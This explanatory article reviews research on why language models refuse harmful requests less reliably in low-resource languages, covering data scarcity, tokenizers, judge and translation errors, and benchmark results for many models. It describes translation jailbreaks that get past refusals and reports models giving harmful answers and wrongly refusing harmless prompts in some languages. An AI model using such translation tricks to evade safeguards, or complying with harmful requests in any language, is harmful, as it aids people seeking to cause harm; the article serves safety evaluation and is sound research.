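# Why language models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages: harder input or too little training

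## What does it mean for the input to be harder or the model to be undertrained?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, train them to decline requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and other serious harm. This training works better in some languages than in others. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmful request that drew a safe reply in English but harmful replies in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which together have tens of millions of speakers.

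The same pattern appears across whole test sets. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) gave a set of harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English and 92.0% in Tajik, as scored by an automatic judge.

Tajik input may be harder for language models, in which case refusal would lag even in a model with ample Tajik training. Or the model may have had too little Tajik training, in which case refusal would catch up once it had more. Both explanations predict the compliance rates Ivanova observed, so we can't tell from those rates alone which is right.

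### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into these tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. To build the list, engineers usually start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample. Frequent English words therefore become single tokens. Words from a language that was rare in the sample tend to be split into several. Shani, Reif and colleagues explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) that this also tends to happen to words in scripts that need several bytes per character.

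Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the tokens before it. Nearly all the Tajik vocabulary and grammar the model will ever learn comes from this stage.

Safety training comes afterwards, and developers usually combine two methods. In supervised fine-tuning they continue the same next-token training on pairs of prompts and good replies, including harmful prompts paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each reply a score r. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, its training minimises

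−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the preferred reply scores well above the rejected one. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested the smallest LLaMa2, an open model from Meta, before and after safety training. Before safety training, 77.4% of the model's on-topic replies to harmful prompts were harmful in languages with plenty of text and tools, compared with 80.4% in languages with little. Afterward, the figure was roughly a third in the first group and 57% in the second. In this model, at least, the gap opened because safety training worked better in languages with more text and tools.

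Researchers score refusal in several ways. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the harmless refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines. Both are needed to tell whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether the prompt was harmful. Some papers instead report the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as not refused. A deflection is a reply that neither refuses nor answers, such as one that repeats the question, wanders off topic or is nonsense.

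A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks take ingenuity, such as an elaborate role-play, but some only require translating the prompt. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, traces the early evidence to Yong, Menghini and Bach. In 2023, they got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating English prompts into languages with little training data. Users can also encounter less reliable refusals without attempting a jailbreak, as when a Tajik speaker types in Tajik.

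### What "low-resource" measures

Studies of this problem sort languages into high, medium and low resource tiers by how much text or tooling exists for them. Researchers use these tiers as a proxy for how much of each language a particular model saw in training, because developers rarely publish that.

One proxy is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers draw on. Aziz and colleagues count a language as high-resource above 1% of the collection, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. By this measure, English, Polish and Japanese are high-resource, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource, and Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba are low-resource. The proxy is coarse, as they acknowledge. Common Crawl runs an automatic detector on each HTML page and records the page's main language, so the share measures pages rather than words, and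 the detector covers only 160 of the world's 7,000 or so languages.

The other usual proxy comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5. It counts labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues and uses Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191, about 88% of the languages sorted, with almost no data of either kind. Ivanova lists Polish in class 4, Thai and Belarusian in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Tajik and Bashkir in class 1. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Yoruba is in a lower class than Belarusian, though it has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian has about 5 million. The classes also depend on which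 catalogues are used, a weakness that *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) documents.

The proxies also do not always match common usage. Aziz and colleagues classify Polish as high-resource, but Ivanova points out that an influential earlier study of refusal presented it as mid- or low-resource. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore be about Polish or about Bashkir, whose situations are very different.

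A deeper problem with inferring causes from tiers is that languages in the bottom tier differ from English in more than the amount of text. Four of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala) use scripts of their own, while seven of their ten high-resource languages use the Latin alphabet. If refusal falls from tier to tier, the cause might be the shortage of text, the script, or something else correlated with both. In addition, neither proxy measures the number of safety examples.

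### Defining the causes by what would change

It is better to define the causes by what would happen if only a model's training data changed than by tiers. When a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in some language X than in English, data scarcity is the part of the gap that would disappear if the model had equivalent training data in both languages, and intrinsic difficulty is the part that would remain.

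Under these definitions, saying that a language is hard, or that a shortage of data explains why models fail in it, is a claim about a training run that usually nobody has carried out. The failures alone don't show that the language is hard, and its membership of class 1 doesn't show that a shortage of data caused them.

Training data in two languages is equivalent when it matches in both amount and variety of content, for safety training as well as general text. File size is a poor measure of amount because the same sentence takes more bytes in some scripts than in others. Variety matters because a model would learn less from a million pages of legal notices than from a million pages covering many kinds of text.

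Intrinsic difficulty can take two forms. There may be a floor, a level of failure that no amount of data in the language would remove, or the model may just need more data in that language to reach the same level. Suppose X still trails English by ten points when both have the same amount of data. If doubling the data for X closes the gap, the model only needed more data. If the gap remains however much data is added, there is a floor. A comparison at a single amount of data cannot distinguish the two.

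"Harder" here can only mean harder for a language model. Shani and colleagues note that children reliably acquire whatever language surrounds them, and that research on children gives no universal ranking of hard languages. Unlike a child, a language model learns only from text, which it receives through a tokenizer, and it has no prior knowledge of sounds or meanings.

### Two shortages

"Too little training" also has two meanings. Pretraining scarcity is too little general text in a language during the first stage of training. Safety-data scarcity is too few examples, in that language, of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered. A model's training data could include a lot of Polish text but no refusals in Polish. To tell which kind of scarcity is responsible, researchers can again change one thing at a time, adding only general text or only safety examples, and check whether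 refusal recovers.

According to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, most studies attribute the less reliable refusals to pretraining. The main source for that view is Shen and colleagues, who translated the same safety examples into high- and low-resource languages, trained LLaMa2 on them, and found that the low-resource languages improved much less. A shortage of safety examples therefore cannot explain the whole gap. But because the languages also differed in how much pretraining data they had, this comparison alone cannot show whether the cause is scarce pretraining data or intrinsic difficulty.

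Safety examples still matter. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B received safety training only in high-resource languages, attacks still succeeded on about 23% of the prompts in MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful requests. Attacks succeeded less often when the training also included examples in the other languages. The two results are compatible, because safety examples may be necessary yet do little in a language that the model has barely read. In that case, the model would need both more general text and more safety examples in that language.

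### Two further suspects

Some of the gap may come from design choices. Engineers decide what sample of text to build the tokenizer from, how many of its entries each language gets, and how many languages share one model. If a gap survives equal data but disappears under a different tokenizer, it counts as intrinsic difficulty by the definition above, though it would be odd to blame the language. Intrinsic difficulty is therefore best understood as relative to a design, and changing the design is a further experiment, separate from equalizing the data. Shani and colleagues conclude from their survey that performance gaps between languages rarely reflect the language itself and mostly come from choices like these. However, the work they survey covers text prediction and ordinary tasks, and refusal may not follow the same pattern.

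The remaining possible explanation is measurement error. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect harmful refusal rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts in Hausa. But the judge, another language model, rated the language of 96.2% of those "refusals" as low quality, and when the researchers read the replies, they found that the model often had not engaged with the prompt. Its Hausa was too weak for it to give harmful answers. Counting such replies as refusals hides a gap between languages. Measurement errors can also create the appearance of a gap where none exists. The same researchers found that machine translation softens harmful language, and a model that answers a softened request may be doing nothing wrong.

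### A worked example

Suppose the measurements are sound, the design is fixed, and someone could run every training experiment the definitions require. The rates in this table are invented.

| Harmful refusal rate (invented) | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| With as much data as English has | 90% | 80% |
| With as little data as X has | 50% | 45% |

With existing models, we can measure only the 90% and the 45%, which are close to the averages Aziz and colleagues measured for high- and low-resource languages. These two figures don't show how much of the 45-point gap comes from scarce training data.

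If we first change the language from English to X and keep the amount of training data the same, refusal drops from 90% to 80%, so difficulty accounts for 10 points. If we then cut the data for X to the amount it really has, refusal drops from 80% to 45%, so scarcity accounts for 35 points.

The two changes can also be made in the reverse order. Cutting the data for English first lowers refusal from 90% to 50%, so scarcity accounts for 40 points. Changing the language then lowers refusal from 50% to 45%, so difficulty accounts for 5 points.

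Both calculations are correct. The splits differ because the language makes a difference of 10 points when data is plentiful and only 5 when it is scarce. Averaging the two splits gives 37.5 and 7.5, but it is unclear what question those averages would answer.

In this example, scarcity explains much more of the gap than difficulty whichever we change first, but with other numbers the order can matter. Suppose English still scores 90% and X 45%, but X would reach only 60% with as much data as English, and English would fall to 55% with as little data as X. Changing the language first attributes 30 points of the gap to difficulty and 15 to scarcity, while cutting the data first attributes 10 to difficulty and 35 to scarcity. Two competent researchers can therefore give opposite answers about which cause dominates, unless the question specifies the level of data at which to compare the languages.

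The right level depends on the purpose. Anyone deciding whether to collect more text in X should look at the right-hand column, since it shows what X would gain. The left-hand column is much easier to fill in, because researchers can discard English text but can't produce more Tajik text on demand. In both invented examples, the easier experiment also gives scarcity the larger share. That result depends on the numbers chosen, but it is a reason to check which experiment supports a claim that scarcity explains most of a gap.

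### What hangs on the answer

Each cause needs a different remedy, and some remedies take far more work than others. If pretraining data is scarce, the model needs more general text, which is slow to gather and hardly exists online for some languages. A shortage of safety data is easier to fix. Lemofouet and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 safety examples into Hausa and had people correct 3,000 of them. But safety examples can make a model worse if it doesn't lack them. After supervised fine-tuning on the corrected examples alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless requests, up from 9.6%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests had no room to improve.

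If the tokenizer is at fault, replacing it usually means repeating much of the training. The test needs fixing before any retraining if the measurement is at fault. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, includes one such fix in its scoring rules, which don't count a reply as safe if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off topic.

Where difficulty persists after all this, developers need safeguards that do not depend on the model's own refusals in that language. One option is a separate filter that translates text into English before judging it. Lemofouet and colleagues report in their review that, for most low-resource languages, this approach detects toxic text better than classifiers that work on the original. Such a filter makes sense as a stopgap whatever the cause, but it has to be permanent if more training cannot remove the remaining difficulty.

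## How far does refusal differ between languages once measurement faults are removed?

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tried a translation jailbreak on GPT-4. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, it worked up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages but less than 15% in high-resource ones. Soon afterwards, Deng and colleagues found that harmful replies were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

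Aziz and colleagues published broader measurements in June 2026. They gave 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages to three small open models from 2024: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal.

| Share refused (%) | Harmful, high tier | Harmful, medium tier | Harmful, low tier | Harmless, high tier | Harmless, low tier |
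|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

The refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 9 percentage points from high-resource to medium-resource languages, and by another 35 from medium-resource to low-resource ones. Refusal of harmless requests rises at the same time, so the models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, not just more permissive. Yoruba accounts for a good part of the rise in harmless requests refused. Without Yoruba, the models refuse 6.5% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, while the refusal rate for harmful requests stays at 43.9%.

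The averages hide large differences between models in the same language. Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful prompts in Swahili, almost as many as in Korean, while Qwen refused 22.9% of the same Swahili prompts. In Amharic, Gemma refused 72.7% and Qwen 4.4%.

### A smaller gap in a ten-language test

A test by government bodies found a much smaller gap. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The tests covered English and nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptable rate in every other language was within about 10 to 15 points of the rate in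 English.

The difference arises partly because the institutes accepted any safe and relevant reply, whether or not it was a refusal. In French, the models refused about 60% of prompts, yet annotators accepted more than 90% of their replies on the two datasets of non-jailbreak prompts. Some of the prompts were harmless, and a model can also answer a dubious question with general information that doesn't help anyone do harm. The refusal rate could therefore be much lower in some languages with little change in the acceptability rate.

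The size of the gap also depends on which languages are tested. Swahili is the only one of the nine languages that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource, and the two models' results in Swahili differed by as much as 31 points within a harm category. They class Farsi (Persian) as medium-resource. In 21 of 496 cases, the Canadian annotator found the English reply acceptable but not the Farsi one, which is consistent with a small gap for medium-resource languages.

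English was not always the safest language. On requests involving private information, it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Other languages fell furthest behind English on prompts that try to override a model's instructions. At least one of the models gave acceptable replies to only about half of these in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. These results come from a single run, and most languages had few annotators.

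### Machine-translated prompts

Aziz and colleagues used prompts translated from English by Google Translate. Machine translation can soften a harmful request or garble it, leaving the model no intelligible request to refuse. Both errors lower the refusal rate on harmful prompts, and both are more likely in languages that translation systems handle badly, so they make the gap between languages look wider than it is.

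To check for this, Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the original, from 0 to 100. Harmful prompts scored 93 to 96 in the high-resource languages and 88 to 94 in the low-resource ones. Harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones in all 22 languages, as softening would cause, but never by more than about 3.5 points.

These scores do not correspond to refusal rates. Thai prompts scored 90.3, below five of the six low-resource languages, yet the three models refused between 71% and 93% of them. Sinhala prompts scored 94.5, above Chinese and Japanese, and the models refused between 41% and 67%. If translation errors caused most of the gap, the models should refuse Thai prompts less often than Sinhala prompts.

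One weakness of this check is that a good translation into English can smooth over an unnatural sentence in Khmer or Burmese. A better test is to have native speakers correct the prompts. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TukaBench* for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. They machine-translated 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and paid native speakers to fix the errors. For Yoruba they avoided Google Translate because it does not reliably preserve the marks on letters that distinguish Yoruba words. Aziz and colleagues did use it, which may have contributed to their odd Yoruba results.

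The gap remained after the corrections. On average, eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, refused 95% of requests in English and 76% in the African languages. Poor translation may explain some of the 44-point gap between the high and low tiers in the older, smaller models, but probably not most of it.

### Judges that read the language badly

An automated judge has to read the same languages that the tested models struggle with, so it may make mistakes too. Aziz and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, by having people label 600 of the replies in low-resource languages, half of them to harmful prompts. The judge and the people agreed on 92.5% of replies, ranging from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili. The judge's errors mostly overcounted refusals, and it found 146 where the people found 127. If all 19 extra refusals were replies to harmful prompts, the true refusal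 rate for harmful prompts in these languages would be about 38% rather than 44%. The judge's errors therefore make the gap between languages look smaller than it is.

The audit was limited because its annotators worked partly from machine translations of the replies and checked none from high-resource languages, where the judge may have made similar errors. Rescoring the same replies with a different judge gives some idea of how much such errors matter. Aziz and colleagues used two judges, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, both models built to classify unsafe content.

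Qwen3Guard supports four of the six low-resource languages. In those four, the average gap from the high tier is about 40 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 41 with Qwen3Guard, so the choice between these two judges barely affects it. But Qwen3Guard also labelled more of Qwen's replies to harmless prompts as refusals than GPT-4o-mini did, by 17 points in Sinhala and 18 in Burmese. The models would therefore look even worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones if Qwen3Guard were the judge.

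The gap between medium- and high-resource languages is less certain and could be close to zero. PolyGuard covers four of the seven medium-resource languages, and when it judges the replies, their average gap from the high-resource languages shrinks from about 9 points to about 3. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 50.5% to 95.6% in Korean and from 57.0% to 95.3% in Japanese, a high-resource language. The judges scored the same replies, so at least one must be badly wrong about them or be using a very different definition of refusal.

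In the joint testing exercise, human and automated labels differed most in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Three of these languages have abundant text, so an automated judge can fail for reasons other than a lack of data. Vij and colleagues found that the most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, which the judge often accepted. It did so in English too, so this error makes models look safer in every language and has no obvious effect on the gap between languages.

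In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that came later in the reply. Farsi refusals tended to begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal seems impolite. This error lowers the measured refusal rate in Farsi and exaggerates the gap with English. The judge was also inconsistent about names. It accepted a story about an outlaw with a Western name who used illegal ammunition, but rejected the equivalent Farsi story, whose character had an Afghan name.

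Akinode and colleagues collected the most thorough human labels. In each of six languages, three native speakers sorted 250 replies from five models into refusals, harmful answers and deflections. Their automated judge, GPT-4.1, matched the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Over all six languages, it agreed with the native speakers on 65% of replies. Newer judges did little better, with Claude Opus 5 agreeing on 68% and Gemini 3.5 on 70%.

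These errors also seem to hide part of the gap. The native speakers labelled 52% of GPT-5.2's replies as refusals, while GPT-4.1 labelled 75% as refusals even for the set of prompts that GPT-5.2 refused least often in those languages. For GPT-4o, the figures are 22% and 52%. The comparison isn't exact because the speakers labelled replies to only 50 prompts, but those prompts would have to be much harder than the hardest set to explain the difference. Akinode and colleagues did not collect human labels for English, so the size of the correction is unknown.

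### Replies translated back into English

Some researchers get around weak judges by translating the replies into English first. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, they used an open translation model from Meta to translate both the prompts and the replies. A second copy of GPT-4 then sorted the translated replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant.

Back-translation adds errors, mainly in low-resource languages. A clear refusal in Igbo can become nonsense in English, as can a clear set of harmful instructions, and the judge will label both irrelevant. Back-translation therefore tends to undercount both refusals and harmful answers in these languages, which widens the measured gap in refusal and narrows the measured gap in harm. Shen and colleagues' results can't show how large these effects are, because a reply garbled by GPT-4 looks the same as one garbled by the translator.

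Reading replies in their original language avoids the problem. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, and Akinode and colleagues used native speakers. But the reply may not be in the language of the prompt. One model in the joint exercise answered half of its Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin.

### Deflections

How researchers treat deflections affects the gap more than any of these errors. Shen and colleagues define the harmful rate as the share of harmful replies among those that were on topic:

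harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless).

The harmful rate covers only on-topic replies, whose share is reported separately. For GPT-4 in Hausa, 76% of replies were on topic, and 32% of those were harmful. So about 24% of all replies were harmful (0.32 × 0.76 ≈ 0.24), 52% were refusals, and 24% were irrelevant. Reading the 32% as a share of all replies would overstate GPT-4's rate of harmful replies in Hausa by about a third.

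The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Among GPT-4's on-topic replies, 28% were harmful in Kamba, a language of Kenya, and 26% in Armenian. But only 65% of the Kamba replies were on topic, compared with 82% of the Armenian ones. Harmful answers therefore made up 18% of all replies in Kamba and 21% in Armenian.

Across the nine low-resource languages in their table, GPT-4 refused about 52% of harmful prompts, gave harmful answers to 22% and went off topic on 26%. In the nine high-resource languages it refused about 99%. Of the 47 points of refusal that it lost, then, 21 became harmful answers and 26 became irrelevant ones. (The paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35% for low-resource languages, but the table averages 30%.)

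Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. That is correct for measuring refusal, but Qwen's refusal rate of 4.4% in Amharic does not imply that it helped with the other 95.6% of requests. If the three models' replies divided as GPT-4's did, harmful answers would account for about 20 points of the 44-point gap in refusal rates between the high and low tiers, and deflections for the rest. The true share of harmful answers may be lower, because small models are more likely to give incoherent replies in a language they handle poorly.

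Counting deflections as safe is the opposite mistake, and it makes Amharic look safer than Swahili. In the human labels that Akinode and colleagues collected, models gave harmful answers to 22% of prompts in Amharic and 29% in Swahili, but they refused only 15% of the Amharic prompts, compared with 62% of the Swahili ones. They deflected the other 63% in Amharic. As with Qwen in Hausa, a weak grasp of the language prevented some of the harm, and that protection may not last as models improve. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, deflections in Amharic fell sharply on one set of prompts, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

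In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "high harmless response rates" on harmful requests. Such a rate may count incoherent replies as harmless, and a single overall figure can't show whether languages differ.

Two further results from Akinode and colleagues suggest that deflections mostly reflect poor comprehension rather than caution. They tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for legitimate ways to get an edge in an online exam. Averaged over eight models, deflections rose from 13% in English to 28% in the African languages, though there was nothing to evade, while refusals fell from 48% to 40%. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused only 1% of harmless prompts in high-resource languages, probably because they used everyday instructions that no one would mistake for harmful ones.

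They also tried prompts that mix English with an African language, as many bilingual speakers do. The models deflected less often than they did with prompts wholly in the African language, and the average share of harmful answers did not rise for any of the six models. Refusals must therefore have replaced most of the missing deflections.

### Harm scenarios from somewhere else

Most test prompts describe harms as an English speaker in a rich country might imagine them. Translation can make such a prompt odd or even harmless. One prompt in the joint exercise asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian annotator who assessed the Cantonese replies pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The models also often failed to recognise Japanese celebrities' names transliterated into Cantonese and replied about something else.

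Akinode and colleagues built their benchmark to separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the language. It contains the translated JailbreakBench prompts, versions of those prompts adapted to African settings with local places and institutions, and 343 new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote about local harms such as mobile-money scams. Each set exists in English and in the African languages. The table averages their results for the same eight models.

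| Prompt set | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios | 95% | 76% | 3% | 13% |
| Adapted to African settings | 78% | 62% | 15% | 19% |
| Written locally | 73% | 59% | 20% | 19% |

Moving the scenario to Africa while keeping the prompt in English lowered refusal by 17 points, almost as much as translating the original prompt did. Models may recognise harm less readily in an unfamiliar setting, or developers may have trained them on the original prompts or close variants, since JailbreakBench and the English sources of the prompts that Aziz and colleagues used are public. Such training would raise refusal most in English.

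Imported scenarios make models look safer than they are in every language, and most of all in English. The gap in refusal shrinks from 19 points to 16 with the adapted prompts and to 14 with the local ones. The gap in harmful answers shrinks from 10 points to 4 with the adapted prompts and disappears with the local ones. The local results need some caution because the researchers had removed prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which by design lowers refusal in English and so narrows the gap. The adapted prompts did not go through this filter, so their results are the better guide.

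This also explains a main result of the benchmark that seems to conflict with the first row. Over all three sets and 16 models, refusal fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts in that average are the locally written ones, on which models gave harmful answers at least as often in English as in the African languages.

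The smaller models also refuse few harmful prompts when native speakers have written or checked them. Aziz and colleagues also used IndoSafety, a benchmark of locally relevant harms in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful prompts, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. These rates can't be read as a language gap, because there was no English version for comparison and many of the prompts concern subtler harms such as misleading information.

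### The gap in newer models

The translated JailbreakBench prompts allow the cleanest comparison between languages, because the requests are the same in every language, native speakers have corrected the wording, and deflections are counted separately. The table gives Akinode and colleagues' results for each model, averaged over the seven African languages.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful answers, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
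|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 86% | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96% | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 100% | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 51% | 32% | 17% |

With 100 prompts per language, differences of a few points could be chance, and the human labels suggest that GPT-4.1 overcounted refusals in the African languages. The models still clearly differ. Grok-4.3 shows no gap, though it refuses less often in English than the other models do. Refusal rates drop by about 6 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, and by 47 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, cheaper model from the same developer as Opus. Harmful answers account for about two-thirds of Haiku's drop.

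Refusal rates also differ between languages. GPT-5.2 refused all 100 prompts in Swahili and 79 in Yoruba, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 83 in Swahili and only 20 in Yoruba. Swahili has the most text and tools of the seven languages, and Yoruba is among those with the least. Amharic is an exception, because most models deflected more often in it than in Hausa, which Akinode and colleagues put at about the same resource level. They suspect the cause is how tokenizers split Amharic script.

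## Are some languages harder to learn when training data is equal?

Existing chatbots learn mostly from English, so researchers can't use them to compare languages at equal training data. They have made that comparison for a simpler skill, predicting text. They train a separate model of the same design on each language's translation of the same documents, then test each model on other translated sentences. If one model predicts its language less well than the others, that language is harder for the design to learn, at least with that amount of data.

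### How to compare prediction across languages

A language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is −log₂ p, in bits. A token given a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Better models have lower surprisal on average. The most common score, perplexity, is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 32 means predicting each token is about as hard as picking from 32 equally likely options.

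Perplexities from different languages are not comparable, because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, and the number of tokens depends on how the tokenizer splits a sentence. In this invented example, two models predict translations of the same sentence.

| Invented example | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Number of tokens | 12 | 20 |
| Surprisal per token | 5 bits | 3 bits |
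| Perplexity | 32 | 8 |

Both models need 60 bits to predict the sentence, so they predict it equally well. But the tokenizer for language B splits the sentence into more tokens, each easier to predict, so B's perplexity per token is a quarter of A's.

Dividing by letters or bytes instead of tokens solves this problem within one language, because a text has the same number of letters and bytes whichever tokenizer is used. Across languages, the result also depends on how each language is written. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch*. If a model needs 12 bits to encode each word, Czech scores 4 bits per letter and German scores 2. Dividing by bytes causes a similar problem, because a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a plain Latin letter takes one.

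The better measure is the total surprisal of sentences that mean the same thing, without dividing by length. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares measures using 50 small models across ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, trained on parallel text of about 20 million words per language. Perplexity mostly tracked the number of tokens (correlation −0.93), and bits per byte tracked the number of bytes (−0.94). Total surprisal had no significant correlation with tokens, bytes or characters, although a sample of ten languages could miss a moderate one. Shani and colleagues recommend scores per character, morpheme or byte over perplexity, while acknowledging that writing systems distort such scores. These results suggest that the distortion is severe.

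One weakness of parallel text is that the translator's wording can affect how easily a model predicts a sentence. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) gives the example of a Spanish sentence with two good English translations, "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess", one of which may be easier for a model to predict. Over thousands of sentences, these differences should mostly cancel out, unless translators into one language consistently choose wording that is harder to predict.

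### Is rich inflection to blame?

Cotterell and colleagues made the comparison with European Parliament speeches in 21 languages, using less than a million words in each. Their main model, which predicted text letter by letter, was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network than the transformers behind today's chatbots. To put the totals on a convenient scale, they divided each by the number of characters in the English version. English and Danish had the lowest score, 0.85 bits, and Hungarian had the highest, 1.09 bits, which is 28% higher.

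The researchers suspected inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark number, case, tense and so on. An English noun has two forms, *book* and *books*, while a Turkish noun has at least 12. Languages with more inflectional categories tended to have higher surprisal (a correlation of 0.59). When they replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained the models again, the correlation disappeared. Finnish had higher surprisal than English before the change (1.05 bits against 0.85) and slightly lower surprisal after it (0.79 against 0.83).

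This shows that the model needed extra bits to predict the endings, but not that it handled them badly. Some endings carry information that the English sentence leaves out, and even a perfect model would need extra bits for them. Others can be predicted from the rest of the sentence, and only extra bits for these would mean that the model had learned Finnish less well than English. Cotterell and colleagues could not tell how many of the extra bits went to each kind.

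A year later, much the same team tried the idea on more languages with better-tuned models. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages to the parliamentary speeches. They estimated a difficulty parameter d for each language or translation from the equation

yᵢⱼ = nᵢ · exp(dⱼ) · exp(εᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is the surprisal of sentence i in language j, nᵢ is the amount of information that the sentence conveys in any language, and εᵢⱼ is random variation. The equation separates a hard sentence from a hard language, and it works even when some translations are missing from the test data. Raising d by 0.1 adds about 10.5% to the bits that each sentence needs.

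German and Hungarian were hardest, and English and Lithuanian easiest. The correlation between inflection and difficulty fell to about 0.1 on the parliamentary speeches and was no longer significant. Finnish was much easier for the better models, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that outliers like it produced the earlier result. In the Bibles, neither the usual order of subject, verb and object nor a preference for prefixes or suffixes predicted difficulty.

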